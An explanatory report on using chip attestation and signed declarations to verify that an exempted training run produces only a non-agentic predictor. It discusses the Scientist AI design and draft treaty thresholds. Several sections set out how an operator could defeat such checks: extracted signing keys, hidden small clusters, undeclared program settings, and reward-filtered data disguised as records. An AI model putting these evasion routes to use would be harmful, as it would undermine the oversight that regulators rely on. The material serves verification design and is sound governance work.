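# Using hardware to verify exempted AI training runs

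## What an exempted training run is and what hardware can report about it

Hardware verification of AI training uses evidence from chips and data centres to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Researchers have proposed it mainly to enforce limits on the size of training runs. Verification would be harder if governments restricted AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, but still allowed developers to train systems that only predict.

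An exempted training run is one that such a regime would permit because the operator declares that the run will produce only a predictor. The operator is the company or state that controls the machines. A separate party, the verifier, has to decide whether the run matched the declaration. The verifier could be a domestic regulator, a treaty body or a rival government with reason to suspect a lie.

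Verification is difficult because predictors and agents are trained on the same machines. To train a predictor, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the outputs match recorded data. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program adjusts the parameters so that the model's actions earn higher scores. On an accelerator, the type of chip that does most AI computation, both jobs consist mainly of very long series of matrix multiplications. An operator could therefore declare a predictor and train an agent. It could also train the predictor as declared and use part of the same cluster for forbidden work, which is harder to catch because every document about the declared run would be true.

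### The leading candidate for an exemption

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine answers questions with probabilities. Its intended uses are scientific research, vetting the actions that AI agents propose, and research on how to build smarter systems safely.

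The organisation LawZero is developing the design, and *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of its central component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs a probability, say 0.05. The training signal depends only on how well such probabilities match a fixed dataset, and never on what happens in the world after someone reads the answer. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance. A claim to exemption would rest on it, regardless of the size or ability of the finished model.

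Two features of the proposal complicate verification. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computation, because its training objective has a single best solution and a longer run comes closer to it. If they are right, an operator has a safety argument for a very large run, which is the kind most proposed limits are meant to stop. LawZero also leaves room for agency outside the Predictor, in ordinary program code that calls it and that auditors can read. An operator could therefore train a predictor honestly and later build it into an agent, which no check on the training run can rule out.

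### The exemption does not yet exist

The exemption is hypothetical. As of December 2026, no enacted law or published treaty draft appears to permit a large training run on the ground that it yields only a predictor. There is also little law to be exempt from, since no country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026, according to Forkast's trade explainer *What is agent compliance*.

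The existing drafts mostly measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and require operators to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. It defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, so it covers predictors as well as agents. The treaty's Executive Council could, by a two-thirds vote, authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these could exceed the cap. A predictor might qualify for a carve-out, but the draft does not name predictors.

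Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) use the same two thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their exemptions are for "safe, application-specific" AI, which is a poor fit for a system meant to answer questions about anything. But they want inspectors to confirm that medium-sized runs use only approved training methods, for instance from a whitelist, which is the closest these drafts come to the check that an exempted run would need. They estimate that training the language models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A predictor on even that scale would use four or five times the compute the cap allows, which is why its developer would want an exemption.

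American bills set the boundary differently, but they don't base it on agents either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department sets rules. The bill's outright ban is based on capability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but he also pointed to a ban on "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design chemical or biological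 weapons.

A good enough predictor could fail both tests without acting on its own. LawZero's example of a dangerous query is a statement about how to make a deadly toxin. The bare Predictor computes a probability for the statement, and separate software then withholds the answer. A second bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced systems at more than 10^26 operations, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket. That threshold also applies regardless of what the operations are for.

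Several academic and advocacy works support treating agents differently, though none is legal text that an operator could invoke. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such a rule would, by implication, leave predictors unrestricted, and it is the closest published proposal to the regime that an exemption presupposes. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal ceilings on a measured "agency level". Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* would bar full artificial general intelligence but allow "passive 'oracles'". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues against relying on FLOP alone, because training computation is an insufficient and possibly misleading measure for agents that reason and plan while they run.

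Diplomacy is even further behind. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

### What the machines do during a run

A large run needs many chips because one chip is far too slow. The treaty draft uses Nvidia's H100 accelerator as its yardstick, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at best. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand of them at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about a month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 chips.

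Three kinds of component carry out a training run. Host processors, the general-purpose chips found in any server, start the training program, read batches of data from storage and pass them to the accelerators. Each accelerator holds a copy or part of the model in its memory. It computes the model's outputs for its share of the batch, measures the error, and works out how each parameter should change to reduce it. Network cards then carry these proposed changes between servers so every copy of the model receives the same update. This cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times, and a host processor periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment.

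The evidence is similarly scattered across the hardware. The host provides records of the program and its files, the accelerator does the arithmetic, and the network card carries the traffic. A verifier who checks only the accelerators could miss a host that feeds them undeclared data, and one who checks only the hosts could miss extra servers on the network. O'Gara and colleagues single out the connections between accelerators as worth checking separately, because knowing which chips worked together helps to test a claim about how much computation a run used.

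### How a signed report works

Computer security already has the basic tools to let a distant verifier check such evidence. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The standard function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same function works on a training program or a dataset of many terabytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

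A hash shows that two files match, but anyone can compute one. A digital signature also identifies the signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a single character of the message changes afterwards, the check fails.

The chip has to be the signer, rather than a person or company as in ordinary business, because the operator is the party under suspicion. The manufacturer therefore builds a root of trust into the chip, which consists of a secret key and a small piece of code that the owner cannot change. When the machine powers on, this code checks the signature on the first layer of software before running it. That layer then checks the next one, and so on. This process, called secure boot, stops the machine from starting with software that the approved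 party has not signed. The chip can also record the hash of each layer as it loads.

A secure enclave protects a program while it runs, in an isolated part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Customers usually use enclaves to run confidential work on somebody else's computer. In an exempted run, the same isolation would keep the operator from interfering with the software that collects the evidence.

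Remote attestation puts these pieces together. The hardware produces a report of what device and software are running, signs it with its built-in key, and sends it to the verifier. Suppose an operator has declared one training program and one dataset, and the verifier wants to check one server. The verifier first sends a fresh random number, here 7316. Protected software on the server hashes the program and the dataset, and a signed report comes back with these (invented) values:

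| Entry in the report | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | 0412 | The register of licensed machines |
| Firmware hash | a91c… | The manufacturer's list of approved versions |
| Training program hash | 5e07… | The operator's declaration |
| Dataset hash | c3d8… | The operator's declaration |
| Random number | 7316 | The number just sent |

The verifier checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has certified, then compares each value in the report with the one it expects. If the operator has added a line to the program that rewards the model for its actions, the program's hash will not match. If the operator resubmits a genuine report from last week, the random number will be wrong. An edited report will fail the signature check. But if the operator has extracted the secret key from the chip, it can sign any values it likes and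 every comparison will succeed. The method therefore depends on the key staying secret while the chip is in a building that the operator owns.

Scher and colleagues are sceptical for more practical reasons. They describe remote attestation as at an early stage and point out that it could fail if nobody knows where the chips are, since an owner could decline to install the firmware that does the reporting.

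### Four questions for the verifier

Even a perfect signed report covers only part of what the verifier needs to know. It helps to break the problem into four questions:

1. Which machines ran?
2. Which software and data did the operator load onto them?
3. What did the machines then compute?
4. Did the operator compute anything else?

The report in the example answers the first two questions for one server at one moment. It leaves the third open, because a program's hash identifies its code but doesn't show what the program did when it ran. An approved program might accept settings from outside, or fetch more data over the network an hour after the report. To find out what the machines computed, the verifier needs records from the run itself and a way to test them.

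Licensed accelerators cannot prove that the operator computed nothing else, because they can supply evidence about their own work but not about an unregistered accelerator in another building. This limit may be tolerable for a full-sized run, because a hidden cluster would have to be large. The treaty draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored facilities, and 16 H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

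Converting a finished predictor into an agent could take far less compute. If 10^22 FLOP of further training were enough, the same 16 chips could do it in about a week. An operator with a copy of the exempted model would then need only a small undeclared cluster, and the records of the original run would not show the conversion.

### Verification and enforcement

All four questions concern verification (showing what happened) rather than enforcement (preventing what the rules forbid). O'Gara and colleagues separate hardware mechanisms along these lines. Some would give outsiders reliable reports about a run, such as the computation, data or training techniques it used. Others would restrict what the machine can do. Under their offline licensing scheme, for example, a chip would operate only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. One component can sometimes do both. Encrypted links between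 accelerators could show which chips an operator had connected and also cap their number. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees combine verification and enforcement more fully.

The distinction matters for an exempted run because of timing. If a verifier learns in March that a run in February trained an agent, the verification has succeeded, but the agent already exists and the operator may have copied its parameters. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The treaty draft addresses this partly through legal powers. Its agency could demand checkpoints during a reported run and order a pause if they looked worrying. These powers work only if the evidence arrives during the run and the operator obeys.

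A pause built into the chip would not depend on anyone obeying an order, but whoever controls the licences could shut down somebody else's data centre. A government might well accept a device that reports on its machines but refuse one that lets a rival switch them off.

Without such a switch, an operator can still break the rules openly. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. If a state expels the inspectors and continues training, the verifier already knows about the violation, and the remaining responses are diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the project.

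## Writing a declaration that hardware can test

An operator who wants the exemption must break the claim "this run trains only a predictor" into clauses that a verifier can compare with hardware records. The claim describes a purpose, which no instrument in a data centre can measure, but chips can record the hash of a file, the operations they carried out and when they did so. Before the run begins, the operator signs a declaration containing the clauses and details of the code, data, machines and amount of computation.

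The most useful source for the clauses is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero researchers and their co-authors published in July 2026 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). Its requirements are premises of a mathematical safety argument, so their wording needs some adapting before it can serve as a legal promise. Five of them concern the training run itself.

### Five requirements for the run

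The first is a fixed dataset. The Predictor trains on observations that the operator finalizes before training starts, and no data from later events may be added. This clause is easy to write because one hash can identify the whole dataset.

The records must also be contextualized, meaning that each is labelled as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Most ordinary text gets the second label. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that stated on a particular date that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The labels are meant to stop the model from imitating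 the people who wrote the text, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but offer no finished algorithm, so an operator would have to declare its own labelling program, and the verifier would have to judge it.

Two further requirements rule out feedback from deployment. No training signal may come from the effects of the model's deployed outputs, and the choice among checkpoints may depend only on measurements made with the fixed dataset. Without the second requirement, an operator could release ten checkpoints to customers and keep the one whose forecasts led to the highest profits. This would select a model for its effects on the world, even if no training step used feedback from deployment.

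Finally, the run may not start from a pretrained language model, one that has already learned from ordinary unlabelled text. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that random starting parameters are preferred because pursuing a lasting goal takes many coordinated choices, and a random network is very unlikely to contain that coordination by chance. The rule means more computation, because the operator cannot build on an existing model. Bengio and colleagues see experiments that start from a pretrained model as useful evidence about the method, but such a run would fail this clause.

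### Consequence-invariance in symbols and in words

The two rules on feedback come from the paper's Requirement 3.36. Under it, nothing in the training objective, the parameter updates or the choice of checkpoint may favour one Predictor over another for what its answers bring about once people use them. The ban covers effects that have already happened, effects that somebody hopes for and effects that are only predicted. Without the word "predicted", an operator could train an agent inside a simulator with no connection to the outside world and argue that no real consequence had reached the model.

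Requirement 5.4 puts the same idea in mathematical form. Let Q be a predictor, so that Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to statement y in context x. J(Q) is its training loss, and ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that one training step turns predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. Now let σ be a swap of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities assigned before training. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the swapped question. For every such swap, training must satisfy:

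J(σQ) = J(Q)

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

In words, training must treat two predictors alike if they are mirror images that lean towards different but equally likely futures. Suppose a committee will choose between candidates A and B after the run, and the evidence favours neither. One predictor gives A a probability of 0.6, and its mirror image gives A 0.4. The evidence supports 0.5, so both are wrong by the same amount and should receive the same penalty. If the operator adds a bonus for forecasts that help A to win, the two predictors get different scores and the first equation fails.

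Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target of the training has this symmetry. That target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities obtained by updating the starting assumptions on the dataset. They also argue, less formally, that any objective that rewards real consequences must break the symmetry. They leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work, and concede that the formal one is difficult to certify from a model's behaviour. It is no easier to check on a chip, because σ rearranges possible worlds and a chip contains only numbers.

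A verifier can test something narrower, namely whether each step had only permitted inputs:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Bₜ, sₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, B for a batch from the declared dataset, s for random numbers generated from a declared seed, and U for the declared program. If this equation holds at every step from a random start, no event after the start can have influenced the parameters. That rules out live feedback from users, but U could still contain a simulator or a reward function, so somebody still has to read the program.

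Bengio and colleagues suggest one structure that a reader could look for, in which the loss has one part for explaining the dataset and another for predicting future consequences, with a stop-gradient between them. A stop-gradient is an instruction that lets the second part use the beliefs learned in the first without changing them. The researchers have not yet established whether this is enough to satisfy Requirement 5.4.

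### One step of prediction and one of reinforcement learning

Anyone reading the program has to distinguish two kinds of training step that share most of their arithmetic. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a prediction step, the dataset supplies both a context x and the text y* that actually followed it. The program changes the parameters in the direction that makes the recorded text more probable:

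∇ log p(y* | x)

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the list of parameter changes that would raise the quantity after it fastest. In a reinforcement learning step the model writes its own text y, and something outside the model gives it a reward r:

r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes the two gradients as differing in where the text comes from and what number multiplies the gradient.

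Suppose a record reads "The Seine flows through Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. A prediction step adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. In reinforcement learning, a model might instead write four answers to a sum, two right and two wrong, and receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5. The answers get weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the step makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised training on recorded answers fits the same formula with every weight fixed at 1.

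| Stage of the step | Next-token prediction | Reinforcement learning | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a batch | Recorded text | Prompts | Yes |
| Generate text | None | Several answers to each prompt, token by token | No |
| Score the text | None | Reward from a checking program, another model or an environment | No |
| Forward pass | Probability of the recorded tokens | Probability of the generated tokens | Yes |
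| Set the weights | 1 for every token | Positive or negative, depending on reward | No |
| Backward pass | Work out the parameter changes | Work out the parameter changes | Yes |
| Update | Apply the changes | Apply the changes | Yes |
| Refresh the generator | None | Copy the new parameters to the generation software | No |

The stages that differ do leave traces. *Jet-RL* (2026) notes that the generation software must receive the new parameters after every step for the model to keep learning from its own current behaviour. Generation also takes a lot of time. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of GRPO training on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Generation took 49 per cent of the average step's time with ordinary answer lengths and 58 per cent with longer chains of reasoning.

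### Why a ban on generating text would fail

A rule based on these figures that bans exempted runs from generating any text would prohibit Scientist AI, the design most likely to seek the exemption. Scientist AI includes an Explainer, a second model that proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record reports that an author claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the proposals, and training adjusts those probabilities to fit the evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components a generator and an estimator, accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading arguments, because the estimator has to judge them neutrally.

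Other prediction methods generate text too. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a model to write a short chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward for a chain c is:

r(c) = log p(next token | context, c) − log p̄(next token | context)

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the reasoning. If that copy gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the reasoning raises it to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The program samples several chains for each context, compares their rewards and updates the model much as GRPO does. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. A chip would detect generation, rewards and weighted updates, but every reward depends on text that was in the dataset from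 the start. The published experiments would still fail to meet a declaration of the kind described here, because they began with pretrained models.

The ban would also miss operators who generate the text elsewhere. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, a method in which a model writes answers, a filter discards those with zero reward, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. An operator could generate and filter the answers on another cluster, save the remaining ones as a dataset and declare its hash. The declared run would contain no generation and no rewards. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that this works because, when rewards are sparse, training on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.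 The filter has in effect already applied the reward by giving good answers a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of 0.

A better test is to check where the training signal comes from. Sampled text is acceptable if the program scores it only by how well it helps explain the fixed dataset, and unacceptable if the score reflects what the text would cause.

A fixed source of answers does not guarantee an honest predictor. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives a positive reward when the model's reasoning ends in the token that the document contains, and zero otherwise. Suppose that "rain" follows a certain context 70 per cent of the time. A model that always answers "rain" receives an average reward of 0.7, while one that answers "rain" 70 per cent of the time, matching the true frequency, receives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the reward favours false certainty. Reinforcement learning on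 mathematics problems with a stored answer key has the same defect. By contrast, the usual prediction loss, −log p, is lowest on average when the model assigns "rain" a probability of exactly 0.7. Bengio and colleagues address the defect by separately requiring that the loss reach zero only when the predictor equals the Bayesian posterior. A declaration should therefore identify the loss function as well as the data.

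### What a chip could observe

Hardware proposals include several ways to check a run against the clauses of its declaration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a guarantee processor, a separate chip that checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules. The operator could describe the whole computation to this chip in advance or log the operations as they happen. Logging suits a run with an Explainer because the exact sequence of operations depends on the length of each explanation, which isn't known in advance. In either case, the guarantee processor could recompute random portions of the work to check that the description or log is accurate.

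Cruder signals may show only that training took place. Training repeatedly changes the parameters in memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that monitoring for these changes could be feasible in under three years. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a single chip's power draw to distinguish training from other workloads with 97 per cent accuracy. Prediction and reinforcement learning both update parameters, so neither result shows which one took place.

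| Clause | What a chip could observe | What needs an audit of data or code | What no chip can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Whether the files and batches match the declared hash | Whether the data includes answers filtered by a reward | Why the operator included some records and left out others |
| Contextualized records | Whether every record has a label in the right format | Whether the labels are correct | Whether a quoted source was telling the truth |
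| No signal from deployed outputs | The inputs to each update and any data arriving from outside | Whether the program contains a simulator or hidden reward | Whether an engineer changed the program after watching users |
| No checkpoint choice by results after deployment | The hash, time and test score of each checkpoint | Whether the test uses only the fixed dataset | A person's reasons for choosing one checkpoint |
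| No pretrained start | Whether the declared seed reproduces the starting parameters | Whether the program generates the parameters or loads a stored model | How many other seeds the operator tried elsewhere |

Hardware cannot record a manager's motive for choosing a checkpoint, but the declaration's entry on checkpoints can commit the operator in advance to a mechanical rule, such as releasing the one with the lowest loss on a reserved part of the dataset. The verifier can then compare the released model's hash with that of the checkpoint the rule selects. This works only if the verifier has access to the released model. The operator could still abandon a disappointing run and declare another, so operators should have to report abandoned runs too.

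A hidden choice can raise the risk only by a limited factor. If a run saves 200 checkpoints and each has at most a probability p of being dangerous, the chosen one has at most a probability 200p of being dangerous. That is tolerable if p is one in a billion, but much less so if p is one in a thousand. A reward inside the training loop has no comparable limit, because it can push the model in the same direction at every step.

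### Effects that enter the next dataset

Bengio and colleagues allow an operator to feed the consequences of deploying a model back into training only as ordinary contextualized observations in a larger dataset for a later run. Suppose a model forecasts a drug shortage, pharmacies stock up in response, and the shortage follows. The health ministry's report of the shortage can go into the next dataset, with its source and date. The next model can then learn that such forecasts sometimes cause shortages. Its score depends on how well it predicts shortages, and causing one does not improve that score.

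A sequence of lawful runs could resemble reinforcement learning. An operator might retrain every day, starting from the previous day's parameters and adding only the results it liked to the dataset. Each run would have a fixed dataset, but the series as a whole would select models for their effects.

Two rules make this harder. The first is that the later dataset must contain everything in the earlier one, which a verifier can check if the operator hashes each record separately and supplies both lists of hashes. The second is that training must start from random weights, which forces the operator to do a full training run each time round the loop. The paper's version of this second rule mentions only pretrained language models, so a declaration should extend it to the operator's own earlier predictors. Neither rule controls which new records the operator adds, which only an audit of the incoming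 data can address.

The definition of consequence-invariant training in Bengio and colleagues' introduction excludes any loop in which deployment outcomes affect how future predictors are selected. But companies routinely redesign a product after seeing how customers use it. If engineers change the next training program because the last model lost subscribers, they have arguably closed the loop themselves, and the hardware will show only that the new program has a different hash. A regulator could require written reasons for every change between runs, but it would be relying on the operator's honesty.

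### A sample declaration

The following declaration is for an invented run called Larch. It uses the same hashes as the signed report in the previous section.

| Item | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Run and dates | Larch, 11 January to 14 February 2027 (35 days); no earlier or abandoned runs |
| Accelerators | 4,096 H100s at one site; the register of their servers includes device 0412 |
| Firmware hash | a91c… |
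| Training program hash | 5e07… |
| Dataset hash | c3d8… (4 trillion tokens of contextualized records for training, plus a reserved test file) |
| Starting parameters | Random, from seed 48151; hash 77b2… |
| Models | Predictor with 100 billion parameters; Explainer with 20 billion |
| Training signal | The loss function in the declared program, computed only from the dataset and sampled explanations |
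| Steps | 300,000, each using 20 million tokens to train the Predictor |
| Checkpoints | One every 1,500 steps, 200 in total |
| Checkpoint rule | Release the one with the lowest loss on the reserved test file |
| Outside data during the run | None |
| FLOP budget | 4.0 × 10^24 |

The budget uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and generating text takes about 2. The Predictor has 100 billion parameters and trains on 4 trillion tokens of records and 2 trillion tokens of explanations, which takes 6 × 100 billion × 6 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the explanations takes the Explainer another 0.08 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on them takes 0.24 × 10^24. The remaining 0.08 × 10^24 is for testing checkpoints and repeating steps after hardware failures.

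This allowance is only 2 per cent of the total, but it is eight times the 10^22 FLOP that the earlier example assumed would turn a finished predictor into an agent, so the operator should have to account for how it uses it. The dates also leave room for undeclared computation. The 4,096 accelerators would finish in about 29 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, but the declaration allows 35 because generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does. At full speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 35 days, three times the declared budget.

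Other kinds of cheating besides altering the program would also contradict an entry in the table. If the operator loaded a pretrained model, the starting parameters would not match those generated from seed 48151. If the rule selected checkpoint 187 and the operator released checkpoint 140, the released model would have the wrong hash. But suppose the operator had spent December generating answers with an agent, keeping the successful ones and labelling them as contextualized records. If it then computed c3d8… from that dataset and carried out the run exactly as declared, every value would match.

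## Checking the machines and software before training starts

Before Larch begins on 11 January, the verifier has to confirm that the 4,096 declared accelerators are genuine and that their servers have loaded the declared software. If each server holds eight H100s, the verifier has to obtain and check signed reports from 512 servers.

Cloud companies already sell this kind of check to customers who trust the program being run. A bank that rents servers, for example, chooses its own program and wants proof that the cloud company cannot read its data or alter that program. In an exempted run, the verifier suspects the party that chose the program, so a product that works well for the bank may be much less useful to the verifier.

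### From the device key to the signed report

Attestation begins in the chip factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each accelerator and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a real device. Without the certificate, the verifier could confirm that the attestation report was signed with a particular key, but not that the key came from a real device.

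Secure boot would still accept old firmware with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed that version too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the usual fix, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and does not run any older version.

The server also records what it loads, in a process called measured boot. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out the usual sequence. Fixed code in the processor starts the firmware, the firmware starts a bootloader, and the bootloader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The hash of each layer goes into a measurement register, a small piece of protected storage. If R is the register's value and H is the hash function, each new layer changes it as follows:

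R(new) = H(R(old), H(layer))

Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a chosen value. The verifier knows the approved layers, so it can calculate the correct final value itself. If the operator loads an altered kernel, the register's value will be wrong from then on. To hide the change, the kernel would need to find another input that returned the register to the correct value, which would mean breaking the hash function.

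On a machine set up for confidential work, the training program usually runs inside a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer whose memory can be read by the hypervisor, the program that creates it. In the confidential version, the host processor encrypts that memory with a key that no software can reach. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Accelerators depend on this protection because, as Intel (2026) explains, a GPU is not a complete enclave on its own. The virtual machine on the host first verifies that the GPU is trustworthy, and the two then exchange keys to encrypt the data that travels between them.

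Intel's documentation describes how a combined check of the host and its accelerators works:

1. The verifier supplies a fresh random number.
2. Software on the server collects signed evidence from the virtual machine and from its accelerators, with a maximum of eight accelerators per request.
3. Intel's verification service checks the host's evidence and forwards the rest to a similar service at Nvidia.
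4. Nvidia's service compares the accelerators' firmware and driver with "golden measurements", its reference values for approved versions.
5. Intel's service combines the findings in one signed result.

The sample result in the documentation covers two accelerators. For each, it shows that secure boot was on, debugging was off, the random number matched, the driver was version 590.48.01 and Nvidia had not revoked the device's certificate. Larch would need 512 of these requests.

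Both services belong to American chipmakers, which would be awkward in a treaty. A verifier can run Nvidia's comparison on its own computers, but the software still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A Chinese inspector checking an American cluster would have to let an American company define what counts as genuine. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

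### Covering the code and data that load later

The boot record stops once the operating system is running, and Larch's training program and dataset load after that. To cover them, software inside the enclave can generate a new pair of keys, called a session key, and include a hash of the public half in the signed report. The private half never leaves the enclave, and the software uses it to sign the hash of each item as it loads, beginning with the training program (5e07…) and the dataset (c3d8…). The verifier can trace these signatures back through the session key to the report, and from there to the key that Nvidia or Intel put in the chip.

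Cloud providers already tie sessions to attestation. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers encrypt a prompt so that only the attested server can decrypt it.

EQTY Lab, an American company, has extended the idea to training records. AIwire (2024) describes its product, Verifiable Compute, as a notary system that records every data object and piece of code used in training. According to the blockchain network Hedera, the product starts with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel Xeon processor and extends its protection to Nvidia accelerators, which the security company NSFOCUS identifies as the H100 and H200. Much of this information comes from promotional material, and commercial customers rarely need a record that would withstand an attack by the machine's owner. Mithril Security's AICert is a similar tool for verifiable training, and it is open source. It was still under development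 in August 2025, when RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised against using it in production.

These records are only useful if they include everything that affects the program's behaviour. A program's settings and start-up options can change what it does without changing its hash. Suppose Larch's program has an option called reward_weight, which is normally zero. An operator who sets it to 0.5 when starting the run would be using the approved program to train something else. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, solves this problem well by putting the settings in a configuration file that the launch measurement covers. The first program to run then enforces those settings.

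Auditors read source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and 5e07… is the hash of that version. A reproducible build lets auditors check that the hash matches the source they read, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that most software builds are not yet reproducible. The usual alternative is to have a trusted third party compile the program, but a rival state may not accept that arrangement.

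Commercial users can enforce attestation by withholding a secret. Nvidia, for example, describes a key broker that releases a model's decryption key only after the machine has passed the check. The verifier of an exempted run cannot do this, because the operator already has the program and the data. A failed check would stop Larch only if the chips required a licence to run, or if the operator feared the penalty for starting without approval.

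The verifier also has to repeat the check during the run. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, but large training runs often stop. *Technical Options* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. After an interruption, the operator may replace a server or restart the program, and either requires a new report. With almost nine interruptions a day, the verifier would have to automate the process and treat any unexplained gap between reports as suspicious.

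### From one accelerator to a whole rack

*Technical Options*, published in April 2025, described Nvidia's enclaves as limited to single accelerators, with support for several planned. Nvidia has since extended its enclaves to eight accelerators in one server, and then to all 72 in a rack.

| Hardware | Accelerators in one enclave | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard mode | 1 | None |
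| H100 or H200, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 host processors | Encrypted |

Some of these changes are very recent. In August 2025, the B200 was still limited to one accelerator per confidential virtual machine, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists it for both single and multiple accelerators.

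The largest step is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of servers that Nvidia announced in January 2026. Nvidia describes the whole rack as a unified security domain. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to protect the host processors, the accelerators and the links between them.

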